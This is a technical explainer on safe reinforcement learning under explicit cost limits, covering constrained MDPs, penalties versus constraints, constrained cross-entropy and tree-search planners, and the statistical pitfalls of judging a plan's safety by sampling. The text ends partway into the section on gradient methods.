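# Safe planning and reinforcement learning under explicit safety constraints

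## The problem: maximise reward while keeping cost below a limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most numerical reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep some measure of harm within bounds. A warehouse robot should deliver quickly without running into people, and a power grid controller should save money without damaging the grid. Researchers usually express this condition by recording harm as a second number, the cost, and setting a limit on it.

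Work on the problem comes from robotics, control engineering and operations research as much as from machine learning. The methods differ mainly in where they apply the limit. A planner can simulate several courses of action and discard those whose estimated cost exceeds the limit. A learning algorithm can subtract a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, or restrict how far the agent's behaviour may change in one update. A separate component can check each action just before the agent carries it out, and replace it if necessary. All of these methods rely on estimates, because in most practical problems nobody can compute the exact cost of a course of action.

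### The constrained Markov decision process

The underlying model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in some state s (for a robot, its position, speed and sensor readings) and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward r(s, a). A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state; in current systems, a neural network usually computes it. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

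The score of a policy is the total reward it earns on average:

J_r(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

E is the average over all randomness in the policy and the environment. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, has one more ingredient, a cost c(s, a), which is often simply 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other. Summing costs in the same way as rewards gives J_c(π), the expected cost of the policy. The designer chooses a cost limit d, and the problem becomes:

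maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

A policy that meets the limit is called feasible. If there are several kinds of harm, each gets its own cost and its own limit. If the designer discounts the cost as well as the reward, a collision late in the episode counts for less than an early one, which is rarely what a safety engineer wants. In practice, limits therefore often apply to the undiscounted total cost of an episode.

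### A delivery robot and a linear program

Suppose a delivery robot can reach an address by two routes. The fast route earns a reward of 10 but causes a collision with probability 0.2. The slow route earns 6 and never causes a collision. The designer allows an average of at most 0.05 collisions per trip.

Always taking the fast route causes four times as many collisions as the limit allows. Always taking the slow route stays within the limit and earns 6. The robot can do better by mixing the two. If it takes the fast route on a fraction p of its trips, it averages 0.2p collisions and a reward of 6 + 4p per trip. The limit allows p up to 0.25, so the best policy randomly chooses the fast route with probability 0.25 and earns an average of 7.

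The same reasoning works for any CMDP that is small and fully known, and Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gives the standard account of it. The trick is to stop searching over policies and to search instead over how often each state and action occur. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent is in state s and takes action a, with later occurrences discounted. Total reward is then just the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a) over all pairs, and total cost is the sum of x(s, a) c(s, a). Both are linear in x. Not every table of numbers x can come from a real policy, since the agent cannot leave a state more often than it arrives there, so the books have to balance. The full problem is:

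- maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)
- with Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d
- and, for every state s, Σₐ x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)
- and no x(s, a) below zero

In the third line, ρ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of arriving in s after taking action a′ in state s′. The sum on the right runs over all pairs (s′, a′). This is a linear program, which standard software solves routinely. The policy's probability of taking action a in state s is x(s, a) divided by the total of x over all actions in s. The robot has one state and one decision, so its program is to maximise 10x_fast + 6x_slow subject to x_fast + x_slow = 1 and 0.2x_fast ≤ 0.05. The solution is again x_fast = 1/4 and x_slow = 3/4.

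The linear program requires every transition probability and one variable for every pair of state and action. A robot that sees through a camera has far too many states for that. Learning methods instead use sampling to approximate the linear program's solution.

In the small case without constraints, some deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state) is always among the best. With a single constraint this can fail, as it does for the robot, whose best feasible deterministic policy earns 6 where the mixture earns 7. Csaba Szepesvári, in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), gives a two-state example where restricting the agent to deterministic policies loses as much as the whole gap between the best policy and the worst. Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*,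 proved for long-run averages that with K constraints the agent never needs to randomise in more than K states, so one constraint requires a random choice between two actions in at most one state. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, have a matching result for discounted rewards.

Even a single random choice may be unacceptable. Szepesvári concedes that in many applications "randomization is just too hard to sell". If a customer or an accident investigator asks why the system acted as it did, saying that it chose at random explains little. But even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

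A constraint also links otherwise unrelated decisions. Suppose half of the robot's trips start from a second depot with a collision-free road. The limit of 0.05 covers all trips, so the robot can now take the fast route on half of its trips from the first depot, although nothing about that depot has changed. An ordinary Markov decision process has a single policy that is best from every starting state, but Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* that the best policy in a CMDP often depends on where episodes begin.

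### Why not simply subtract a penalty?

An alternative is to drop the limit and subtract a fixed penalty λ from the reward for each collision, which leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The fast route is then worth 10 − 0.2λ and the slow route 6, so the two are equal at λ = 20. With a smaller penalty, the robot always takes the fast route and averages 0.2 collisions per trip, while with a larger one it always takes the slow route and earns one unit less reward per trip than the limit would allow.

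At a penalty weight of exactly 20, every mixture has a penalised reward of 6, so the right policy ties for best with driving fast every time. Even knowing the ideal weight in advance therefore does not help. The belief that it does is called the scalarisation fallacy, and Ding and colleagues warn against it.

The critical penalty of 20 is the difference in reward, 4, divided by the collision probability, 0.2, so it does not depend on the limit. If the designer relaxed the limit to 0.1, the best policy would take the fast route half the time and earn 8, but the critical penalty would still be 20. If better sensors halved the risk of the fast route, the critical penalty would rise to 40. A designer who knows only what level of harm is acceptable therefore cannot work out the penalty. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made this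 one of their main arguments for stating safety requirements as constraints.

Penalties have also been hard to choose in experiments with neural networks. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tested fixed penalties in Ant-Circle, a task that rewards a simulated four-legged robot for running in a circle. A penalty of 1 produced policies with massive constraint costs, while a penalty of 5 kept the robot from learning to earn any reward. A good value also does not carry over from one task to another. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, found that the same penalty coefficients led to drastically different behaviour in different simulated robots, because the size of the rewards varied widely between them. They add that rewards grow during training, so a penalty that suits a fully trained agent may far outweigh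 the rewards it earns early on.

More recently, *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested an agent that had to avoid lava. It included the lava penalty in the reward and tried nine weights from 0 to 1. Even the smallest non-zero weight, 0.01, reduced lava visits to nearly the minimum. That is a safe outcome, but it means that adjusting the weight gave little control over intermediate levels of lava visits.

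The robot is an extreme case because its trade-off between reward and collisions is a straight line, so a penalty can only select the two ends. A CMDP with many states has a trade-off curve with many corners. Some penalty will reach each corner, and one of them may lie close enough to the limit. If the curve is smooth and each extra unit of allowed cost adds less reward than the last, a suitable penalty recovers the constrained optimum exactly.

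Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, accept this for convex problems (roughly, those whose trade-off curve never bends the wrong way) but argue that deep learning problems are rarely convex. Their counterexample is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x below some level ε between 0 and 1, for x between 0 and π/2. Every penalty coefficient below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the constraint, while every coefficient above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies it with room to spare but gives the worst possible value of the objective. This is worse than the robot's case because even at the critical coefficient of 1, where the two ends tie, the right answer lies between them and does not minimise the penalised objective.

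The difficulty also arises in simple settings. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the problem. But no fixed weighting of the three rewards guarantees that the agent learns this policy, because under any weighting, some policy that neglects one of the two regions scores at least as well.

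In practice, people find penalties by trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, a systematic search took seven runs to find the right coefficient for a neural network that needed at least half of its parameters to be zero. They also argue for constraints on grounds of accountability, which may matter more than the extra computation. An inspector can check a limit of 0.05 collisions per trip, whereas lowering a penalty from 25 to 19 makes the cautious robot reckless but looks like routine tuning in the project's records.

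Penalties can still be appropriate. When the quantity is a preference rather than a requirement, such as a smoother ride, there may be no natural limit, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt such cases from their argument. An algorithm can also adjust the penalty weight as it learns, raising it while cost is above the limit, which brings the limit back into the problem.

Another objection is that constraints only move the difficulty, because someone still has to write down the cost function, and a gap in it can make the agent unsafe just as a faulty reward does. Ray and colleagues answer that costs can be learned from human judgements, as rewards can, and that a separate cost function is likely to be reusable. For example, a function that detects a robot striking a person is relevant whatever the robot's job is. The second point seems right, but it concerns convenience. The objection still stands,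 because a constraint can only limit what the designer's cost function measures.

### Which limit? Averages, bad days and single steps

So far the limit has applied to an average. It is not the only choice. Write C for the total cost of one episode. The main kinds of constraint are:

- Expected cost: the average of C over many episodes is at most d.
- Chance: the probability that C goes above a stated level is at most δ.
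- Conditional value at risk (CVaR): the average of C over the worst share of episodes, for example the worst tenth, is at most d.
- State-wise: the cost stays within its limit at every single step.

On a single trip the robot can collide at most once, so its expected cost equals its probability of a collision. Over longer episodes the two can differ, so it matters which one the constraint limits. Take a day of 20 trips as the episode, with a limit of one collision per day, which is equivalent to the old limit of 0.05 per trip. Assume that the robot carries on after a collision and that the trips are independent apart from the choice of route. The robot can mix its routes by tossing its coin before every trip, or by tossing it once in the morning and taking the same route all day.

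| How the robot chooses | Reward per trip | Collisions per day | Days with a collision | Collisions per day, worst tenth of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast with probability ¼, decided before each trip | 7 | 1 | 64% | 2.9 |
| Fast with probability ¼, decided each morning | 7 | 1 | 25% | 5.7 |
| Always slow | 6 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Both ways of mixing satisfy the expected-cost constraint and earn the same reward. A chance constraint that allows collisions on at most 30 per cent of days permits the morning coin but not the other. A CVaR limit of 3 for the worst tenth of days permits the other but not the morning coin, which concentrates its collisions in a few very bad days. A state-wise ban on collisions rules out both and leaves only the slow route. An operator could therefore report full compliance or a serious breach from the same accident log, depending on which constraint was specified.

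A designer can, however, enforce a chance constraint through an expected-cost constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses the fact that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. If the robot averaged 0.05 collisions per day, for example, it would have a collision on at most 5 per cent of days. The method is conservative, especially when unsafe steps come in bunches. In the morning coin example, the average is 1, so the inequality only shows that the probability is at most 100 per cent, while the true probability is 25 per cent.

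The appropriate kind of constraint depends on the harm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives a torque limit on a robot's joint as a typical state-wise constraint, since exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. A bound on the probability of a crash suits a spacecraft landing, and CVaR is common in finance, where the concern is the size of rare losses.

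One version of the state-wise constraint limits the expected cost of each step, and another requires every step to comply with probability 1. The first version still allows risk to be averaged within a step. A robot that tosses its coin before each trip has an expected 0.05 collisions per trip and satisfies this version, although the risk is 0.2 whenever the coin comes up "fast". The difference matters in practice. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a case study of heating and cooling control, compares a fixed penalty, a penalty that adapts to the measured violations, and a correction applied to each action. The adaptive penalty holds the average violation near a threshold but does not constrain individual steps. Only the correction acts directly on each action, and it requires a predictive model.

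Most research nevertheless uses expected cost, largely because expected costs add up over time just as rewards do. Every tool for estimating future reward therefore also works for future cost, and the linear program stays linear. Chance and CVaR constraints generally break that structure and need special algorithms. Stricter kinds of constraint also tend to reduce reward, as the slow route does. But convenience for the algorithm is a poor reason to choose a safety requirement, and an average doesn't show how bad the robot's worst days are.

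### Safe after training, or safe throughout

The condition J_c(π) ≤ d applies only to a policy, so an agent can exceed the limit while learning and still end up with a feasible policy. Suppose the robot does not know that the fast route is dangerous and tries it 100 times to find out. It should expect about 20 collisions, but the limit allows only 5 in that many trips. It would then need 300 consecutive slow trips to bring its running average back to 0.05 collisions per trip.

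Costs incurred during training matter when an agent learns in the real world, but not when it learns in a simulator. Ray and colleagues expected real-world learning to become more common because people are hard to simulate. They proposed reporting three figures for every algorithm: the final policy's reward, its cost, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. The cost rate can distinguish agents that finish with identical policies but incur very different costs while learning.

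Wachi and colleagues sorted several dozen algorithms by whether their safety guarantees hold during training, only after it has converged, or not at all. In their table, many of the widely used deep learning algorithms for expected-cost limits have neither kind of guarantee. Algorithms with a guarantee during training typically address constraints that must hold at every step. Learning from a fixed set of recorded data avoids unsafe actions during training, since the agent does not act while it learns, but someone must first collect suitable data.

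Guarantees during training also require a starting point, such as a policy already known to be safe or some knowledge of how the environment behaves. The robot has a safe policy, which is to take the slow route, but how often it may test the fast route depends on what it knows about the risk. If it knows beforehand that the risk of collision is at most 0.2, it can take the fast route on one trip in four and stay within its limit on average from the first day. If it can't rule out that a collision is certain, it can take the fast route on only one trip in twenty.

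## Planning by sampling and checking possible futures

To check a plan in simulation before carrying it out, an agent needs a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Engineers can derive this model from physics or train a neural network on recorded experience. The agent must also predict the reward and cost of each simulated step.

Robot planners commonly use model predictive control. At every time step, the controller simulates many sequences of actions over a planning horizon of H steps, picks one, carries out only its first action, observes the new state and plans again. Prediction errors build up along a simulated path, so the controller discards the rest of the plan and starts each new simulation from where the robot actually is.

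### The cross-entropy method

If actions are continuous quantities such as steering angles, the controller cannot list every sequence, and sequences drawn at random are rarely good. The cross-entropy method improves the draw in rounds:

1. Sample: draw N action sequences from a normal distribution, which has a mean and a spread for each action in the sequence.
2. Score: simulate each sequence and add up its predicted reward.
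3. Keep: retain the k sequences with the highest scores, known as the elites.
4. Refit: set the mean and spread of the distribution to those of the elites, and return to step 1.

The samples vary widely at first and then cluster around a good plan. In *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) drew 500 sequences of eight actions in each round and kept 12. They stopped after about eight rounds, or sooner if the samples had almost stopped varying.

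A cost limit changes only the third step. Min Wen and Ufuk Topcu introduced the constrained version in 2018. It first checks which sequences are feasible. If there are enough of them, it keeps the feasible sequences with the highest reward. If there are too few, it ignores reward and keeps the sequences with the lowest cost. The search therefore moves towards safe plans first, and pursues reward only once it has found enough of them. Wen and Topcu used the method to search for policy parameters, while later planners apply it to action sequences.

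Liu and colleagues explain why subtracting a large penalty for each violation can fail near a hazard. Suppose that only 5 of the 500 sequences are safe and the method keeps 12. With a penalty, the elites are the 5 safe sequences and the 7 least bad unsafe ones, so the new mean shifts towards the unsafe region and the next round contains more unsafe samples. The constrained method refits to the 5 safe sequences alone. If only one sequence is safe, however, the refitted distribution has no spread and the search stops. Requiring a minimum number of safe sequences before ranking by reward avoids this.

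### Why an average of safe plans can be unsafe

Model predictive path integral control has no cut-off between elites and the rest. It averages all the sampled sequences and gives those with more reward a larger weight. If sequence i has predicted reward Rᵢ and its action at step t is aᵢ(t), the planned action is:

a(t) = Σᵢ exp(η Rᵢ) aᵢ(t) / Σᵢ exp(η Rᵢ)

The parameter η sets how sharply a sequence's weight increases with its reward. With η = 1, a sequence whose reward is 2 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times the weight.

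Averaging action sequences is dangerous when there is more than one way around an obstacle. If a pillar stands straight ahead of the robot, the two best sequences may pass it on the left and on the right. Both are safe and equally fast, but their average would steer the robot into the pillar. Discarding unsafe sequences before averaging doesn't help, because both of these pass the check. This problem can arise whenever the set of safe plans is not convex, meaning that a blend of two safe plans can be unsafe.

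The cross-entropy method also averages when it refits its mean, so it has the same weakness if the controller executes the final mean. The remedy is to execute a sequence that the planner has simulated and checked. Liu and colleagues return the elite sequence with the highest reward. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses the weighted average only as the centre for a second batch of samples, then checks that batch too and selects its best single sequence.

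### Scoring a plan by its worst prediction

A planner can only reject a dangerous sequence if its model predicts the danger. Liu and colleagues studied a robot that starts with no model of how it moves and no description of what is unsafe, only a signal each time it breaks a constraint. They trained an ensemble of four or five neural networks to predict the next state, each on 80 per cent of the data. The predictions of such networks tend to differ more where data are scarce, so the amount of difference serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce. A separate classifier learned to label states as safe or unsafe.

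Their robust cross-entropy method simulates every action sequence with every network. It averages the predicted rewards over the ensemble but takes the worst case for cost:

cost = Σₜ βᵗ max_b c(s_b,t+1)

Here s_b,t+1 is the state that network b predicts after step t, and c is 1 if the classifier labels that state unsafe and 0 otherwise. A feasible sequence must have zero cost, so a sequence is infeasible if even one network predicts a violation. The discount β, set to 0.4, does not affect which sequences are feasible. When no sequence is feasible, β makes a violation five steps later count about 1 per cent as much as an immediate one, so the method prefers to postpone violations. This makes sense if replanning may still find a way to avoid them.

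They tested the method in Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues' collection of simulated benchmark tasks. A simple "Point" robot or a two-wheeled "Car" robot must reach a goal, which then moves elsewhere, while avoiding hazardous areas and fragile vases. Level 2 tasks contain more obstacles than level 1 tasks. Two other planners used the same learned models but applied a large penalty for violations. One used the ordinary cross-entropy method, and the other picked the best of 5,000 random sequences. The table shows the number of violations in the first 10,000 steps of training, averaged over three runs.

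| Task | Robust cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with penalty | Random search with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, level 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point, level 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car, level 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car, level 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The robust planner earned slightly less reward than the other two. Since all three used the same models and simulated them the same way, the table mainly measures the benefit of treating safety as a constraint rather than a penalty. It does not isolate the effect of worst-case scoring.

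The gap between the planners and methods that learn without a dynamics model was much larger. On the level 1 Point task, the planners needed about 10,000 steps of experience, half of them random. A policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier needed 4 million, about 400 times as many, although the paper gives the factor as 40. The comparison may favour planning somewhat, because the planner used the relative positions of objects, which make the dynamics easier to learn than the benchmark's default simulated lidar does.

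Even the best results include violations, because the classifier learns what is unsafe from unsafe examples. Liu and colleagues consider such violations acceptable for a tomato-picking robot that damages some tomatoes. Where violations are more serious, the researchers suggest training on historical data or in a simulator.

### Planning in a learned world model

A world model compresses each camera image into a compact code and predicts the next code, along with the reward and the cost. This spares a robot from predicting whole images, most of whose content has no bearing on safety. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) runs the constrained cross-entropy method inside such a model. At each decision, its planner simulates 500 sequences of 15 steps and refines them over six rounds. A critic, a network trained to predict future reward, estimates the reward beyond the last simulated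 step.

The planner multiplies a plan's average predicted cost per step by the length of the episode, and the plan is feasible if the result is below the cost limit. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 2, the total predicted cost of a 15-step plan must stay below 0.03, so one clearly predicted unsafe step is enough to rule a plan out.

The limit is 2 rather than 0 because the learned cost model gives a small positive value even in safe states. With a limit of 0, the planner might never find a plan that qualifies, and it would then always rank plans by cost rather than reward. Huang and colleagues found that a limit of 2 led to nearly zero actual cost in the camera-based tasks.

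Scaling up the cost of the next 15 steps to estimate the cost of a whole episode assumes that the remaining steps will be similar. This assumption fails if a hazard lies just beyond step 15. One variant of SafeDreamer therefore adds a critic that estimates future cost, and ranks feasible plans by reward minus a multiplier times predicted cost. This variant behaved more cautiously than the basic planner in a task with many obstacles.

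Another variant trains a policy in the background on experience simulated by the world model. It does no planning at decision time, so each decision is much faster. SafeDreamer's main reported result, a 94.3 per cent reduction in cost at a reward similar to that of earlier world-model methods such as LAMBDA, comes from this variant, not the planner. In a task with moving obstacles, planning at each step earned more reward than the trained policy. In a pushing task, however, the trained policy learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push it quickly, which the planners had difficulty discovering with short sequences.

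### What to do when no sampled plan is safe

The constrained cross-entropy method falls back on the plans with the lowest cost, and the lowest-cost plan is often to stand still. Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a simple navigation task in *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*. A forbidden region lies across the lane from the start to the goal, so the robot can reach the goal only by leaving the lane or crossing the region. The constrained method obeyed both constraints in all 20 runs and never reached the goal.

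Their alternative, TierCEM, takes an ordered list of constraints. It removes the sequences that break the first constraint, then any remaining ones that break the second, and so on. If a constraint would remove every remaining sequence, the method keeps the ones that break it least, all of which still satisfy the constraints above it. With progress towards the goal first on the list, the forbidden region second and the lane third, the robot reached the goal in all 20 runs, leaving the lane each time but never entering the forbidden region. When the last two constraints were swapped, the robot stayed in the lane and entered the forbidden region instead.

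A weighted sum of penalties did equally well after tuning, but it needed different weights for each ordering. With equal weights, the robot broke the more important constraint in all 20 runs under one ordering and in 11 of 20 under the other.

Whether reaching the goal is an improvement depends on the task. A delivery robot at a blocked road should probably stop, and the designer can make it do so by giving progress the lowest priority. But a robot with too much momentum cannot stop in time, and its best available plan may be the mildest collision.

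PECTS, a planner by Kaypak and colleagues, tries to repair unsafe plans before discarding them. It simulates each action sequence several times with networks drawn at random from an ensemble. At every step it checks the simulated state with a learned safety certificate, a function that measures how far a state is from danger (see the section "Correcting an action before it is carried out"). If any simulation of a sequence fails this check at step t, the planner replaces the actions up to t with the corresponding actions from another sequence that has passed so far. It leaves the later actions unchanged, which keeps the sequences varied, and continues simulating from the new state.

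If every sequence fails at the same step, the planner restarts the search. After five failed attempts, it enters a recovery mode. In this mode, it drops both the reward and the hard constraint and searches for the actions that most increase the safety margin, giving more weight to the next few steps.

Kaypak and colleagues tested PECTS on three simulated vehicles, each with two tasks. They trained five controllers per task and ran each for 200 episodes. PECTS had no violations in any of the six tasks. A similar but simpler planner, which used a safety classifier and a penalty of 1,000, had none in five tasks, but only 89.5 per cent of its episodes were safe in the sixth. It earned more reward than PECTS in all three tasks that involved driving in a circle. PECTS needed its recovery mode early in training but never in the final evaluation, so the evaluation did not test recovery. The vehicles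 also had a sensor that labelled nearby states as safe or unsafe, which let them learn about obstacles without hitting them. The robots in Liu and colleagues' tests had no such sensor.

### Tree search with a cost budget

Model predictive control does not by itself track cost already incurred. Suppose the designer allows one unsafe step per episode and the planner accepts any plan with at most one unsafe step. The planner can choose a plan whose first step is unsafe, carry out that step, then replan and do the same again, until every step of the episode has been unsafe. A target of zero avoids this problem, as does SafeDreamer's scaling if the limit is low enough. A designer who wants to allow some cost needs to subtract the cost already incurred from the budget before each replanning step.

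Monte Carlo tree search, which became known through computer Go, can include such a budget. It suits problems with a modest number of distinct actions. The root of the tree is the present situation, and each branch is an action followed by a possible observation. Each simulation follows a path down the tree, adds a node at the bottom and continues with a simple default policy. The planner then uses the result to update the average reward of every action along the path. It chooses actions with high average rewards more often, but adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

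Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, extended this to problems with a cost limit. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is one in which the agent sees only part of the state and must plan from its history of actions and observations. Their algorithm, cost-constrained POMCP, stores two averages for each action a after each history h: the future reward Q_R(h, a) and the future cost Q_C(h, a). During the search it chooses the action that maximises:

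Q_R(h, a) − λ Q_C(h, a) + κ √(log N(h) / N(h, a))

The last term is the bonus, in which N counts how often the search has visited a history or tried an action there, and κ sets the size of the bonus. The multiplier λ is the price of a unit of cost. After each simulation, the algorithm adjusts it by a small step size α:

λ ← λ + α (Q_C(h₀, a) − d)

Here h₀ is the present history, a is an action that currently looks best in h₀, and d is the cost limit. The algorithm raises λ when the estimated cost is above the limit, which shifts the search toward safer branches, and lowers it when the estimated cost is below the limit. It keeps λ between zero and a fixed maximum.

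A penalty on cost cannot by itself produce the right mixture of actions, as the delivery robot example showed. Lee and colleagues therefore look for actions whose values after the penalty are nearly equal, and choose among them at random so that the average cost equals the limit.

After each real action, the algorithm works out how much of the budget remains. If π(a) is the probability with which it chose action a, and c(a) is the immediate cost of that action, the new budget is:

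d′ = [d − π(a) c(a) − Σ π(a′) Q_C(h, a′)] / (γ π(a))

The sum runs over the actions it might have chosen instead, and γ is the discount factor. These other actions matter for the delivery robot, which has a budget of 0.05 collisions per trip and takes the fast route a quarter of the time. If it randomly selects the fast route, its budget for the rest of the trip must rise to 0.2, that route's full risk. This still meets the limit on average because the slow route uses none of the budget. If the budget stayed at 0.05, the route the robot had just chosen would be infeasible.

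Lee and colleagues compared their algorithm, cost-constrained POMCP, with a simpler tree search that avoids any action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit. They tested both on Rocksample, in which a simulated Mars rover must find and collect valuable rocks, with a cost limit of 1. The simpler search averaged costs between 12.7 and 16.3 because its early estimates put every action over the limit, so it acted at random. Cost-constrained POMCP stayed below 0.8 on all four maps, the largest of which has more than 7 million states.

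They also tested it on the video game Pong, with a cost for moving the paddle away from the centre of the screen. With a cost limit of 50, it won by 20.7 points to 2.8 on average, at a cost of 49.95. With a limit of 30, it only drew level with its opponent. With a limit of 20, it lost heavily and still exceeded the limit, with a cost of 25.4.

Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold UCT*, argue that this approach updates the budget unsoundly, so the agent can exceed the limit even when the search has already found a safe policy. They also object to relying on a single multiplier, λ, because the search uses its simulations on plans that are too cautious or too risky until λ settles near the right value.

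Their own algorithm instead stores a trade-off curve at each node, listing the best reward found for each level of future cost. After each simulation, it updates the curves of earlier nodes by combining those of later ones, and removes any point that a mixture of other points can match or beat. To choose an action, it finds the points just below and just above the remaining budget d, with costs c₁ and c₂, and picks the higher-cost point with probability (d − c₁) / (c₂ − c₁). The delivery robot's curve has a point with cost 0 and reward 6 and another with cost 0.2 and reward 10. A budget of 0.05 gives a probability of (0.05 − 0) / (0.2 − 0) = 0.25 for the fast route, as the linear program did. If every point is over budget, the algorithm takes the action with the lowest expected cost. Kurečka and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed earlier constrained tree searches, including in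 a simulation of a vehicle crossing Manhattan.

Other papers adapt the search to different kinds of problems. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs* (2022) extends the multiplier approach from discrete to continuous spaces. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a CVaR limit on the worst outcomes.

### Short horizons and slow decisions

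A planner cannot avoid a hazard that it detects too late. One vehicle in the experiments of Kaypak and colleagues moves at up to 1.5 metres per second and can brake at 3 metres per second squared, so at full speed it needs half a second and 0.375 metres to stop. Their planner simulates 25 steps of 0.02 seconds each, which is exactly half a second. With only 10 steps, it would look 0.3 metres ahead at full speed. If a wide wall were 0.35 metres away, driving on at full speed would look safe, although the vehicle could no longer stop in time.

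A perfect model does not remove the problem. Huang and colleagues gave one planner the actual simulator instead of a learned model, with a 15-step horizon and no critic. It still struggled to stay safe in a task with moving obstacles, which they attribute to planning over a short horizon without a cost critic. A cost critic or a safety certificate can account for what happens beyond the horizon, but it is another learned estimate that may be wrong.

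A longer horizon takes more computing time and enlarges the space of sequences that the planner has to search. SafeDreamer's planner already simulates about 45,000 steps for every decision (500 sequences, 15 steps and six rounds). The robust cross-entropy method makes up to about 128,000 network predictions with four networks. When Huang and colleagues planned with the true simulator, they could run only 150 sequences per round. In the smallest Rocksample map, tree search needed more than two seconds per decision to match the reward of a solver that had prepared its policy in advance, which is acceptable for a rover but too slow for a car in traffic.

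### Plans whose violations the simulations missed

When outcomes are random, a planner usually estimates a plan's risk by simulating it several times. If a plan has a 5 per cent chance of a violation and the planner simulates it 20 times, the chance of seeing no violations is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Seeing none in 20 simulations is weak evidence of safety, since it rules out only risks above about 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

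Searching over many plans makes this much worse. If ten plans each have a 5 per cent risk and each is simulated 20 times independently, the probability that at least one shows no violations is about 99 per cent. Risky plans are often faster, for example because they pass close to an obstacle, so a planner that ranks the plans without observed violations by reward will tend to choose one with an estimated risk of zero and a true risk of 5 per cent. Each estimate is unbiased before the search, but the search selects plans whose violations happened not to appear in the simulations. Searching more plans with the same number of simulations for each makes such a choice more likely.

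More simulations per plan help but take more computation. If a planner considers 500 plans, about 180 simulations of each are enough to keep the chance of accepting any plan with a 5 per cent risk of a violation at or below 5 per cent. That is nine times as many as before. Choosing a plan first and then testing it with fresh simulations takes less computation. With 59 fresh simulations, a plan with a 5 per cent risk has a 95 per cent chance of showing at least one violation. But if the planner responds to each failure by testing the next candidate in the same way, the selection effect returns. With 14 such plans, the chance that at least one passes is about one half.

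Replanning gives some protection, because the controller carries out only the first action of each plan and simulates again from the next state. A danger it missed may show up while there is still time to avoid it. However, each new plan is also selected by a search, so it has the same bias.

Rare harms are even harder to detect. A planner needs about 3,000 simulations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one violation from a plan with a risk of 1 in 1,000. By the same arithmetic, the 1,000 episodes without a violation in each task of the published PECTS evaluation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, even if the episodes are independent.

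All of these calculations assume that the model is right. If it places an obstacle half a metre from its true position, a plan that hits the obstacle can look clean in any number of simulations, and the search may favour that plan because the model shows a clear shortcut. Scoring by the worst member of an ensemble catches the error only if at least one network gets the danger right, and networks trained on similar data can share a mistake. (Methods that require safety under every plausible model belong to "Exploring safely when the dynamics are unknown".)

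Errors can also misdirect the sampling. In *Safe Learning-based Gradient-free Model Predictive Control Based on Cross-entropy Method*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2021) warn that an unexpected disturbance, such as wind acting on a quadrotor, can trap the cross-entropy method in a bad region. They add a separate controller that changes the planned action only as much as safety requires. In *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly correct the output of a path integral planner.

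## Gradient methods: multipliers, penalties and barriers

A planner repeats its search at every step, which is often too slow. Most deep reinforcement learning instead trains a neural network in advance to map each state directly to action probabilities. Training then has to enforce the cost limit, because nothing checks the network's actions afterwards unless the designer adds a safety filter.

### The policy gradient

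The network's weights, θ, determine the probability π_θ(a | s) of each action in each state. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the weights so that expected reward rises fastest:

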